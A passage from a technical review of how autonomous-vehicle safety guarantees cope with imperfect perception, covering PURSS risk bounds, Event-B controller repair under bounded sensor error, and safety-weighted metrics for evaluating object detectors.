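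Scarbro and colleagues did prove a limit on the total risk for a vehicle with perfect perception that never gets stuck. If the shield accepts a risk of at most $\lambda$ for each action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n}$$

At the strictest setting in their study, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the upper limit on the risk after 30 steps is 96 percent. The real risk may be much lower, but the theorem does not prove it. As with PURSS, a guarantee that sounds reasonable for one step means little over a whole drive unless the risk per step is tiny. The researchers left a similar theorem for imperfect perception to future work.

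In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) model a camera-guided system in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and verify safety within that model. They then measure how far the guarantee applies to the real world. Reporting the doubt about real conditions separately is more honest than giving a single figure, but measuring it still requires data from the conditions in which the system will operate.

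### Errors that last

The count of 1,800 errors an hour does not show how long each error lasts. There could be 1,800 separate errors of a tenth of a second each or one continuous error of three minutes, and the average confidence would be the same.

An error that lasts for one update does little harm, because the car starts braking only a tenth of a second late. Raising the response time in the RSS formula from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds covers this delay and adds 4.7 metres to the required following distance. If errors in successive updates were independent, long runs of them would be extremely rare. Even with a 95 percent set, the car would assume too high a speed for the lead vehicle nine times in a row only about once in seven billion hours.

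Successive errors in perception are usually not independent, because tracking software carries mistakes over from earlier measurements. The software also takes time to follow a sudden change. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the estimated speed lags by half a second, the estimate is 4 m/s too high. Under a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, an error that large would occur in one update in 32,000. With the lag, it would occur nearly every time the lead car brakes hard, which is when the safe distance matters. Engineers can't treat a known lag as random noise, but they can add it to the response time.

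Long-lasting errors barely change the distance that the Gaussian calculation requires. If each error lasts ten seconds, an hour contains 360 separate chances of an error instead of 36,000, so the car needs 102 metres instead of 104 to keep errors to one in a billion hours. But each error then lasts long enough to cause a crash. Czarnecki lists this problem among the open challenges and writes that engineers must consider uncertainty over time and for the combined output of all the sensors.

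### Missed objects have no interval

A wider interval, like a fixed margin, doesn't help when the software fails to detect a car. Every world model in the credible set leaves that car out, so the set doesn't contain the real situation and the stated confidence level is wrong.

PURSS could in principle cover objects that the network detects faintly. A detector gives each candidate a score, and the credible set can include situations in which a low-scoring candidate is real as well as situations in which it is not. But the standard detector in *Foundation4D* proposes 900 candidates at every moment, and most of them are background. Suppose that 900 background candidates each have a calibrated and independent 0.01 percent chance of being real. The chance that none is real is only 91 percent. To reach 95 percent, the set would have to allow for nearly 400 of them. Many would be nowhere near the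 car's path, but the others would make the car brake for objects that do not exist. And if the network produces no candidate where a pedestrian is standing, the set still does not account for her.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a way to respond to some missed objects. When a separate monitor detects signs that perception has failed, the software constructs a plausible alternative scene and compares the risk of the car's planned path there with its risk in the perceived scene. For example, if radar registers something ahead but the camera network does not, the alternative scene might contain a stopped car. The vehicle starts a safety manoeuvre if the planned path is much riskier in the alternative scene, but carries on if the path is just as safe, even when the perception error is large. This slows the car less than braking at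 every disagreement, but it works only when the monitor detects the failure. If every sensor misses the object, there may be no disagreement to detect.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) includes failed detections in its safety bound. A mobile robot uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to identify hazards such as the area around a wet-floor sign. A mathematical filter then keeps the robot out of those areas. The guarantee holds only if the robot identifies each unsafe area before entering it. The paper therefore uses a function that gives the probability of detecting an unsafe area from one new measurement, based on the area's position relative to the robot.

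They recognised that a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is probably hard to detect at the next. Their bound therefore reserves a share $\gamma$ of the total allowed risk $\delta$ for situations so difficult that the model can't detect the hazard at all. For the remaining situations, they set the detection probability deliberately low to compensate for the correlation between successive measurements.

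An invented example shows why the first step matters. Suppose a car's network cannot detect one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and detects any other pedestrian with 90 percent probability in each update. If the updates are independent, the chance of missing an ordinary pedestrian ten times in a row is one in 10 billion. The chance of missing a random pedestrian all ten times is still about one in 10,000, almost entirely because of the undetectable ones. Driving more slowly would give the network more updates but would not help it detect those people.

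The bound includes an explicit term for the risk from undetectable hazards, which PURSS lacks, but someone still has to supply its value. The robot also has an easier task than a car because it can stop at any moment, while a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 metres to stop. To estimate $\gamma$ for a car, engineers would need records of the people its perception failed to detect. If they use another program to label those records, it may miss some of the same people.

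## Widening a controller by worst-case error bounds: the Event-B method

PURSS attaches a probability to its credible set. If engineers know the largest error perception can make, they can use sets of possible situations without probabilities. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) starts with a controller that is provably safe under perfect perception. It then adds a limit on the perception error and works out which of the controller's actions are still safe. Salay and Czarnecki, who had worked on PURSS, developed the method with Hasuo and others in Japan. Hasuo describes it as a more general form of the PURSS approach.

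This guarantee is stronger than the one in PURSS. As long as no error exceeds the limit, the repaired controller is always safe, however often errors occur and however long they last. Long-lasting errors were a problem for the probability calculations, but this proof covers even a speed reading that is 2 m/s too high for a whole journey.

### A pool heater with a faulty thermometer

Event-B is a language for modelling a system as a set of states and events. Each event has a guard, which is the condition under which it can happen, and an action, which changes the state. The engineer also writes an invariant, a condition that must always hold. Software then generates statements to prove, and if they are all true, no sequence of events can break the invariant.

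Kobayashi and colleagues use the example of a heated pool. An unstable water supply can change the temperature by any amount, and the controller must then bring it to between 30 and 40°C. The controller has three rules:

- Below 30 degrees, heat the water to a temperature in the range.
- Between 30 and 40, change the temperature only by an amount that keeps it in the range.
- Above 40, cool the water to a temperature in the range.

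Exactly one rule applies at any temperature. With a perfect thermometer, the proof is easy because each rule allows only changes that end in the range.

The next step, uncertainty injection, duplicates the state. The model now has a true temperature $t$ and a perceived temperature $\hat{t}$. The engineer states which true temperatures are possible for each perceived one. For a sensor with an error of up to three degrees, this set is

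$$\varepsilon(\hat{t})=[\hat{t}-3,\ \hat{t}+3]$$

The software rewrites the model so that the controller chooses its rule based on the perceived temperature, while its heating and cooling change the true temperature. The invariant also refers to the true temperature, because safety depends on how hot the water actually is.

The original proof now fails. Suppose the thermometer reads 29 degrees when the water is at 32. The controller applies the rule for cold water, which allows heating by up to 11 degrees, so the water can reach 43.

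### Two ways to repair the controller

When a controller reads 29 degrees, the true water temperature can be anywhere from 26 to 32. If it is below 30, the heating rule should apply, and otherwise the rule for water already in the target range should.

Action-preserving repair allows only changes that every possibly applicable rule would allow. For water between 26 and 30 degrees, heating by 4 to 10 degrees is always safe, and for water between 30 and 32, heating by 0 to 8 degrees is. The repaired controller must therefore heat the water by 4 to 8 degrees, where the two ranges overlap. This leaves the water between 30 degrees (26 plus 4) and 40 degrees (32 plus 8).

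This repaired controller does nothing to the water that the original could not have done with a perfect thermometer. It is therefore safe for the same reason as the original, and it keeps any other restrictions the engineers wrote into the rules.

Action-repurposing repair lacks that second benefit. It takes an action from one of the rules that might apply and limits it to amounts that are safe at every possible true temperature. The controller may then heat water that is already warm enough, which the original rules would not have allowed. Kobayashi and colleagues try this repair only if the action-preserving one fails.

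They automated the process in a plug-in for Rodin, a program for writing and checking Event-B models. A controller with $n$ rules has up to $2^n-1$ combinations of possibly applicable rules, so three rules give up to seven combinations and 20 give up to more than a million. The plug-in discards those that cannot occur. With a three-degree error, for example, no reading is consistent with both the heating and cooling rules. With a seven-degree error and a reading of 35, the true temperature could be anywhere from 28 to 42, so all three rules might apply.

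### The largest tolerable error

The method can also show how accurate a sensor needs to be. In their case study, Kobayashi and colleagues imagine a developer choosing among thermometers, where the more accurate ones cost more. To save energy, they restrict the controller to changing the temperature by at most 4 degrees when the water is already between 30 and 40 degrees.

Readings near 30 are difficult because the water might be too cold or already warm enough. The table uses the hardest reading for each sensor. The third column shows the heating needed if the water is as cold as it could be, and the next two show the limits if it is as warm as it could be.

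| Largest error | Reading and possible true values | Heating needed | Limit under the energy rule | Limit for safety alone | Repair that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 28 (26 to 30) | 4° | 4° | 10° | action-preserving |
| 3° | 27 (24 to 30) | 6° | 4° | 10° | action-repurposing |
| 5° | 25 (20 to 30) | 10° | 4° | 10° | action-repurposing |
| 6° | 24 (18 to 30) | 12° | 4° | 10° | neither |

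The action-preserving repair therefore tolerates errors of up to 2 degrees, and the action-repurposing repair tolerates errors of up to 5 degrees. Developers can use the cheaper sensor if they drop the energy rule when readings are uncertain.

If neither repair is feasible, then for at least one sensor reading, no available action is safe at every true temperature consistent with that reading. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest buying a better sensor or relaxing the safety condition. With a six-degree error, for instance, the controller would work if the pool were allowed to reach 42 degrees. The Event-B method finds this problem at the design stage, whereas Scarbro and colleagues' simulated aircraft could get "stuck" without a safe action when it was already on the taxiway.

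### The same steps for following another car

Kobayashi and colleagues mention a misjudged car ahead only as motivation, but their steps also work for the RSS following distance. In the usual example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the safe distance is 79.1 metres. Suppose the measured speed of the lead car is wrong by at most 2 m/s, the measured gap is wrong by at most 1.5 metres, and the ego vehicle's measurement of its own speed is exact.

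In the worst case, the lead car is actually travelling at only 28 m/s and the gap is 1.5 metres shorter than measured. The safe distance behind a car at 28 m/s is 86.4 metres, so the measured gap must be at least 87.9 metres.

In the best possible true state, the lead car is travelling at 32 m/s, the safe distance is 71.4 metres, and the gap is 1.5 metres longer than measured. The ego vehicle is therefore certainly too close when the measured gap is below 69.9 metres. Between 69.9 and 87.9 metres, the measurements don't determine whether the vehicle may drive freely or must brake. The action-preserving repair works here because driving freely includes braking, so braking satisfies both rules. The repaired controller brakes whenever the measured gap is below 87.9 metres.

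At this distance, a lane would carry about 1,160 five-metre cars an hour instead of 1,280. The ego vehicle would also sometimes brake unnecessarily. In the best case, it starts braking with 18 metres more than it needs.

The proof applies only when errors stay within the assumed limits. If the lead car is actually travelling at 27 m/s, 1 m/s below the slowest speed allowed for, the ego vehicle's gap can be 3.4 metres too short, and it can hit the lead car at 5.2 m/s. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that, with fixed thresholds, an analysis would also have to treat any violation as a total failure of the sensor channel, even when a late detection would still have prevented the crash or made it milder. The framework therefore combines the two approaches by treating the distance at which a sensor first locates an object to within set error ranges as a random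 quantity, and then assuming the largest error in those ranges.

The heater's invariant also applies only after the controller has acted, so the water may overheat in the meantime. A car can't allow a similar lapse because a collision can't be undone. The method also handles only systems that change in separate steps, whereas a car keeps moving between checks. The RSS formula can cover this continuous motion, provided that the response time includes the wait for the next check.

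### An Event-B model of an RSS controller

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) applies Event-B to RSS itself. In its scenario, the ego vehicle must cross a lane and stop at a set point on the hard shoulder, with three other vehicles nearby. Ordinary RSS would prevent collisions but might leave the car trapped in its lane. The model therefore uses goal-aware RSS, an extension by Hasuo and others that also guarantees that the car reaches its goal. The model divides the manoeuvre into four stages and works backwards from the goal to find the condition that must hold when each stage begins.

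For the final stage, the car must always have enough room to stop at the target with comfortable braking. From 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres. The researchers proved that a car with a Simplex architecture maintains this condition after every control cycle, even if its normal driving policy is a black box. The decision module checks whether the condition could fail if the policy accelerated as hard as possible for the next two cycles. If so, it switches to the baseline controller, which cruises and then brakes. The check covers two cycles because the policy drives for one more cycle before the switch takes effect. The researchers worked out this switching condition while trying to complete the proof.

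The researchers built the model at three levels of detail (the whole controller, its modules and the individual manoeuvres) and proved that each level obeys the one above. They give the models for the last two stages and outline how the same approach works for the first two. Rodin's automatic provers are weak with real numbers, so the researchers had to complete every proof by hand. The model assumes that a lane change takes a fixed time and that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, which is stricter than the basic RSS proof, where the car in front may brake.

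The case studies leave out perception errors, so the controller knows each position and speed exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest, as a basic remedy, adding a perceived target position to the model and deriving a safety margin from its largest possible error. With an error of up to 1.5 metres, the car would have to aim for a point 1.5 metres before the measured target, and might stop three metres before the real one. The margin prevents overshooting, but the model's goal would have to change from stopping exactly at the target to stopping within a range.

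### Where a hard limit could come from

The Event-B method takes the error bound as given. A manufacturer can supply one for a thermometer, but testing a neural network reveals only the largest error found so far. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) notes that controllers designed to tolerate bounded perception errors generally assume the bound. The paper proves one for a narrow task, in which a network works out a camera's position relative to a flat sign.

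The sign's shape is known, so a program can calculate the black-and-white image an ideal camera would record from any position. The researchers trained the network on such images and tested it on a grid of 1.58 million camera positions and angles, in steps of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. The largest position error was 375.4 millimetres. To cover positions between grid points, they added 58.3 millimetres, based on a limit on how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. The proven error bound is therefore 433.7 millimetres.

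That is a large error for a camera between 0.35 and 1.5 metres from the sign, and more than seven times the median error of 57.3 millimetres. The bound also holds only if the whole sign is in view and the difference between the real image and the calculated one stays within a set limit. The result is still important because it covers images the network has never seen.

In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) obtain a similar guarantee by elimination. They divide the possible camera positions and angles into boxes and calculate, for each box, every pixel where the target could appear. They then discard the boxes that could not have produced the actual image and narrow down the rest. The remaining set must contain the true position, which is the kind of input the Event-B method needs. Noisier images generally give larger sets.

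Both approaches rely on the exact geometry of objects such as stop signs or runway markings. Pedestrians have no standard outline, and neither approach estimates the speed of a moving car. The limits of 2 m/s and 1.5 metres in the following example would therefore have to come from tests and would be only as reliable as those tests.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses statistical error limits but makes them less conservative. It divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate limit for each, because a network may be accurate in one region and poor in another. One of its two case studies is a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. The error set in the Event-B method can also depend on the state, so engineers could allow, for example, half a metre of error for nearby cars and 1.5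 metres for distant ones. With statistical limits, though, the proof would rest on bounds that hold only with a certain probability, and very high probabilities would again be hard to check.

### Errors that grow and data that arrive late

Kobayashi and colleagues assume that errors do not accumulate. After every action, the controller gets a new reading whose error is within the limit, whatever happened before. This assumption suits a thermometer better than tracking software, which builds on its earlier estimates. Suppose the software loses sight of the lead car and assumes that the car is keeping its speed. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the speed error exceeds 2 m/s after a quarter of a second and the distance error exceeds 1.5 metres after about 0.6 seconds. The method would need a limit that grows with the time since the last sighting. Santa Cruz and colleagues also certify each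 image separately and leave drift between sightings to future work.

Delay is easier to bound because engineers can measure it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* deals with cars that send their object list over a wireless network to an outside computer, which plans the path and sends it back. The system accounts for the delay by using a longer response time in the RSS formula.

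The researchers measured response times by making a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timing the car's reaction. In 99 percent of runs, the car reacted within 0.319 seconds with its own planner and within 0.450 seconds with the outside one. With the accelerations from the 30 m/s example, these times give safe distances of 70.8 and 76.8 metres, so the slower response adds six metres.

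The researchers add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, which gives the car time to prepare its own planner. Preparation reduces the time needed to switch planners from 96 to 54 milliseconds. In the example, the states would be:

| Gap at 30 m/s | State | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| At least 76.8 m | safe | uses the outside planner |
| 73.2 to 76.8 m | guarded | still uses it, but prepares its own planner |
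| Less than 73.2 m | dangerous | switches to its own planner and brakes |

The researchers also made eight test drives in Ulm, Germany, using longer response times to make critical situations easier to create. Seven times, the car entered the guarded state and returned to the safe state without having to switch. Six times, the situation became dangerous after the car had prepared its own planner, and four times the situation went straight from safe to dangerous.

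The response times are limits that hold in 99 percent of cycles, not true worst cases, so at ten cycles a second they are exceeded about once every ten seconds. The researchers consider this sufficient because the next cycle comes a tenth of a second later and will very probably be on time. That is reasonable for isolated delays but not for a network fault that lasts several seconds, which the system has to catch through separate checks on service quality. The extension allows for late data but assumes that the object list is correct.

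### Limits on what perception can miss

A specification that allowed for an undetected pedestrian anywhere would leave the car hardly able to move, as would the equivalent μODD. To handle missed objects usefully, the Event-B method would need a limit on what perception can miss.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model perception errors with probabilities. Their model switches at random between detecting an object and missing it, and they derive conditions under which an adaptive cruise control remains stable. Stability means roughly that disturbances do not grow out of control, which is different from avoiding all collisions.

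*Perception Simplex* (2022) proposes a hard limit instead. The car runs a conventional lidar algorithm alongside its neural networks. Because the algorithm follows fixed geometric steps, engineers can prove which obstacles it will detect. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

$$y\ \ge\ kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for $k$ and 0.2 metres for $b$, the algorithm would detect anything at least 0.7 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres. Leaving out the response time, a car braking at 4 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from 20 m/s, so this would be its highest provably safe speed for such obstacles. At 30 m/s it needs 112.5 metres, and at that distance the guarantee covers only obstacles taller than about 1.3 metres, which excludes many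 children. For a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, the guarantee begins at 10 metres and the safe speed is 8.9 m/s (32 km/h).

This gives the specification the proven statement it requires about which objects the car cannot overlook. But the algorithm establishes only that an obstacle exists and does not identify it, and the car's only response to an obstacle the networks missed is a full stop.

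## Using rule models to decide which perception errors matter

Engineers can also use a rule model to set requirements for perception. They work out which perception errors would make the ego vehicle break the rules and require the perception system to avoid those, instead of widening the rules to tolerate errors. Mobileye's concepts of safety-critical misses and ghosts and the PURSS definition of a risky misperception both use this idea.

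Researchers usually rank detectors on public leaderboards by how accurately they find objects in a fixed collection of recordings. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast thinks these rankings have little to do with a car on the road, because a car combines several sensors and many objects make no difference to how it should drive. For example, RSS requires the same action whether or not there is an object 50 metres off the side of the road, so Weast doesn't count missing that object as a sensing failure.

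This is a sensible way to decide which errors to count, but when Weast treats ghosts as merely uncomfortable, he assumes that other drivers keep a safe distance. Applying the method also requires a better record of the scene than the car had, for example to know that a missed object was 50 metres from the road.

### Two missed cars

Two errors of the same size can have very different effects. In this example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and perception fails to detect a car 40 metres ahead in the same lane. The table uses the RSS parameters from the earlier examples and two possible speeds for the missed car.

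| Speed of missed car | Safe distance | If both cars hold their speed for 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 59.1 m | the ego vehicle hits it at a closing speed of 10 m/s |
| 25 m/s | 26.3 m | the gap grows to 60 m |

A leaderboard scores both errors the same, because in each case a car of the same size is missing from the same place. Sorting the missed objects by distance wouldn't separate the two cases either. Under RSS, the first car requires immediate braking and the second requires no response, because they are moving at different speeds.

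### A safety score built on RSS distances

The usual accuracy scores are based on recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. A detection normally counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over object types.

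*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) adds RSS to these scores. The group, at the University of Tübingen, first presented the method in 2020. For every labelled object in a recording, the program predicts where the object and the ego vehicle will go during the time the ego vehicle needs to brake to a stop, plus 10 percent. For a vehicle braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s², that is 5.5 seconds. If perception misses an object that is predicted to come closer than the RSS distance during that time, the miss is safety-critical. The program uses separate RSS distances for traffic in the same direction, oncoming traffic and sideways gaps. It ignores traffic lights, so a car that should stop at a red light still counts, in case its driver doesn't stop.

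The score for detection starts from an average of two ordinary measures:

$$S_D=\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\frac{\text{misses}+\text{ghosts}}{\text{real objects}}\right)+\text{average overlap of the boxes}\right]$$

The program lowers the score for inaccurate bounding boxes, and lowers it more when the object is close. It then multiplies the score by a factor for the worst safety-critical miss. This factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries, 0.5 if it would risk serious injuries and 0 if somebody would probably die. The choice depends on the estimated impact speed and on whether the other road user is protected by a vehicle's bodywork. Another factor falls from 1 to 0 as the delay in detecting relevant objects rises from 0.1 seconds to the full braking time.

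Volk and colleagues show the effect on one scene from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, in which they raised the speeds to create a possible collision. The detector found five of the nine objects and reported no false ones, so its precision was 100 percent and its recall 56 percent. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist in danger of being hit, which made the safety score zero. If all four had been irrelevant to the ego vehicle, precision and recall would have been the same, but the safety score would not have dropped to zero.

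The researchers also compared three neural networks, on KITTI and in simulated scenes. Each cell gives the mAP followed by the safety score.

| Test | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
| Rural road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

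On the motorway, RRC found only 4 percent of the objects and came last by mAP, but it came first by safety score. Volk and colleagues attribute this to RRC detecting more of the objects that mattered than the other two networks did. All three motorway scores fall in the band labelled "insufficient, high risk of fatality", so even the top-ranked network is unfit for use there.

In the rural scene, RRC's recall was 14 percent, yet its score of 0.79 counts as "very good". The scene contained only two objects, and one was always too far away to come within its RSS distance. The high score is deserved if RSS is right about which objects matter, but otherwise it makes a detector that misses most objects look better than it is.

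The score also has no unit. Volk and colleagues set the middle factors by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into levels, without using crash data. An engineer can use the score to compare two detectors, but can't convert a score of 0.79 into failures per hour or check it against a failure-rate target.

### A successor without RSS

Members of the Tübingen group have since replaced the RSS test. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, write that it does not give the best results in safety-critical situations. They also found that parts of the older score overlap, since a late detection and a collision often occur together. Their new score rates each object by whichever of several measures indicates the most danger, including the time to a collision and how closely the two vehicles will pass, and it covers vehicles approaching from behind. It multiplies this rating by the likely severity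 of the injuries. It gives the worst case 16 times the weight of an ordinary object, and the second worst four times, so that one terrible miss still affects the score clearly when there are many good detections.

Gamerdinger and colleagues combine objects and lanes in one score because an error in one can worsen an error in the other. A missed car in the next lane does no harm while the ego vehicle stays in its own lane. If the perception system also misplaces the lane boundary, the ego vehicle may drift into the car it missed. On DeepAccident, a dataset of accident scenes, the combined score identified dangerous errors that the ordinary scores did not.

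Dropping RSS has a drawback for pedestrians. The new score treats a pedestrian as fully critical inside a circle whose radius is the distance the pedestrian can cover in four seconds, about 5.6 metres at walking pace. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The circle alone would therefore not flag a missed pedestrian crossing 40 metres ahead, even though the car could no longer stop in time at that braking rate.

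### Mapping where an error can matter

The Tübingen scores rate errors in recorded scenes. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues at Nvidia, 2022) instead calculates in advance the region around the ego vehicle in which an error could matter. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control theory technique that works backwards from a collision to every situation that could lead to it.

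Five numbers describe a situation $z$: the other vehicle's position ahead and to the side, the angle between the two vehicles, and both speeds. Let $\ell(z)$ be the distance between the vehicles' outlines, which is negative when they overlap. The program calculates

$$V(z)=\min_{u_E,\,u_C}\ \min_{0\le s\le T}\ \ell\big(z(s)\big)$$

where $u_E$ and $u_C$ are the steering and acceleration of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle, and $T$ is the time the ego vehicle takes to react and stop. $V$ is the closest the two vehicles could come under any behaviour the model allows, even if both steer towards each other. If $V$ is negative, a collision is possible and the other vehicle is inside the zone. The researchers calculated $V$ for a grid of 7.2 million situations, which took less than four minutes. Looking up one object then takes 4.5 milliseconds.

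The zones were tested on ghost vehicles, which the perception system reports but which do not exist. The sample requirement is that no ghost may make the ego vehicle brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction time of half a second, because harder braking could get the ego vehicle hit from behind. The program therefore treats the ghost as a real vehicle and checks whether the ego vehicle could hit it while braking at only 3.5 m/s². If it could not, the ego vehicle never needs to brake harder than that, and the ghost is harmless.

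Topan and colleagues ran a published detector on nuScenes, another public driving dataset, and it reported 4,644 ghost vehicles. Only 35 of them, or 0.75 percent, lay in the zone. For comparison, the researchers drew a circle around the ego vehicle, with a radius equal to the stopping distance plus an allowance for the vehicles' size. The circle flagged 305 ghosts but missed 13 of the 35. One of the 13 was stationary outside the circle and pointed towards the ego vehicle, and a real car there could have accelerated into its path. The circle also flagged a stationary ghost that stood off to one side and faced the opposite way, although no steering or acceleration could have brought the two vehicles together before the ego vehicle stopped.

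To cover missed objects, engineers would change the calculation so that the ego vehicle tries to avoid the other vehicle. The calculation would then give the region in which even a perfect reaction comes too late, and perception would have to detect the other vehicle before it entered that region. Topan and colleagues say their method could handle this, but they left missed objects, pedestrians and cyclists for later work.

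### How cautious a test should be

An advantage of using rule models offline is that a perception test can assume that every other car might swerve at the ego vehicle. A driving rule that assumed this would make traffic impossible, but in a test the only drawback is that engineers must fix some errors that would never have caused a crash. Topan and colleagues criticise RSS-based tests on this point because, in their account, those tests assume that both vehicles brake and so overlook a neighbour who might swerve. The criticism is a little unfair to Volk and colleagues, who also check the RSS sideways distance, although that distance covers only the modest drifting that its parameters allow.

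If a zone is too large, though, it stops separating important errors from unimportant ones. The Nvidia model allows a car to steer by up to 10 degrees at any speed up to 20 m/s. At that steering angle, a car with a three-metre wheelbase would turn with a radius of 17 metres, which at 20 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of about 2.4g, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. A follow-up from Nvidia, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, describes the first zones as typically larger than necessary and divides them by manoeuvre to reduce their size.

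Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, take an intermediate approach for motorways. They count an object as relevant if it can change the set of trajectories open to the ego vehicle. They assume worst-case behaviour from the other vehicle, within a fixed limit on acceleration in any direction, and require the ego vehicle to obey the traffic rules once its reaction time is over. They apply the method to each pair of vehicles separately and don't rely on lane markings, since a test recording may not include reliable ones.

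Mori and colleagues also point out that ordinary benchmarks already exclude some objects, but without a safety justification. KITTI leaves out objects that look too small in the image, and nuScenes sets a maximum distance for each type of object. Replacing these cut-offs with an explicit safety rule seems a clear improvement, even if people disagree about the rule.

### Wrong labels and long errors

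A detector can put a box in exactly the right place and still cause harm by giving it the wrong type. Salay and colleagues proposed a measure for this, "incurred severity", before they developed PURSS. As Hoss and colleagues explain it, engineers feed the driving policy first the detector's world model and then the true one, and compare the worst harm that could follow from each of the two resulting actions. If $\pi$ is the driving policy, $s$ the real situation and $s'$ the world model, then

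$$\text{incurred severity}=\text{harm}\big(\pi(s'),s\big)-\text{harm}\big(\pi(s),s\big)$$

Suppose severity is scored from 0 (no injury) to 3 (death), and a driving policy slows to 30 km/h beside pedestrians but passes cyclists at 50 km/h. Perception labels a pedestrian as a cyclist. If she steps out, the worst outcome is 3 at 50 km/h and, say, 1 at 30 km/h, so the incurred severity is the difference, 2. The same mistake would score 0 under a policy that slows equally for both.

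The measure therefore reflects what the car would do, but every update to the driving policy changes the results. Salay and colleagues had also worked it out only for objects given the wrong type, not for missed objects or wrong positions. PURSS avoids the dependence on a specific driving policy by assuming only that the policy obeys RSS, so engineers don't need to know the policy.

How long an error lasts also matters. Weast asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed. *The missing link* (2021) gives engineers a way to answer by defining a "hazardous misperception pattern" as a driving scenario together with all the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it.

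An ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary car 150 metres ahead needs 15 metres to respond and 112.5 to brake at 4 m/s², so it must detect the car at least 127.5 metres away. If perception updates ten times a second and misses the car in the first seven updates, the ego vehicle still stops in time. If it misses the first eight, the ego vehicle hits the car at about 3.5 m/s. Eight misses scattered among correct detections would give the same recall but do no harm, as long as the tracking software kept the car in its list.

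The Nvidia zones work on one frame at a time, so they don't separate brief perception errors from lasting ones. Topan and colleagues acknowledge that an error would probably have to last for some time to be dangerous, and suggest adding a model of how well the rest of the car copes with short failures.

### Estimating the risk on the road

All these measures need a correct record of the scene, which a moving car doesn't have. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* makes do with the alternative scene that its software builds after a monitor reports a failure. The software predicts many possible futures for the perceived and alternative scenes and gives each future a danger rating. With $A$ for the danger in the perceived scene and $B$ for the danger in the alternative one, the risk of the failure is

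$$R=P(B>\theta\mid A\le\theta)$$

In the best version tested, the threshold $\theta$ is set so that 99 percent of the futures in the perceived scene stay below it. The software raises the alarm when it estimates with high confidence that $R$ is above 0.9. Because $\theta$ depends on the perceived scene, a dangerous situation that is perceived correctly doesn't set off the alarm by itself. For example, if a van cuts in while the perception system misestimates the speed of a distant cyclist, most of the danger comes from the van, and the perception error adds little.

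The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios with missed objects, ghosts and other errors, 24 of which ended in a collision. Their method raised the alarm in 22 of the 24 and in five of the 76 harmless scenarios. They also tried the Nvidia zones as an alarm. The published rates imply that the zones flagged 23 of the collisions but also 71 of the harmless scenarios. That makes them almost useless as an alarm, although Topan and colleagues designed them for testing, where false alarms matter much less.

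Half of the new method's alarms came about three seconds or less before the collision. At 20 m/s, a car travels 60 metres in three seconds, which is only just enough distance to stop for a stationary object with a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s².

The test also gave the method a large advantage, because the alternative scenes came from the simulator's true data with a little noise added, typically 0.2 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. The experiment therefore supports the method's last step, judging the danger, but doesn't test the harder steps of noticing the failure and reconstructing the scene.

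### What the tests take on trust

Testing perception in this way requires recordings with every object correctly labelled. According to Mori and colleagues, nuScenes labels an object only if the sensors recorded points on it. A pedestrian missing from the sensor data therefore gets no label, so even a good safety score does not penalise a detector that misses her. These missing labels also affect ordinary accuracy scores, but they matter more for a score meant to find rare, fatal misses.

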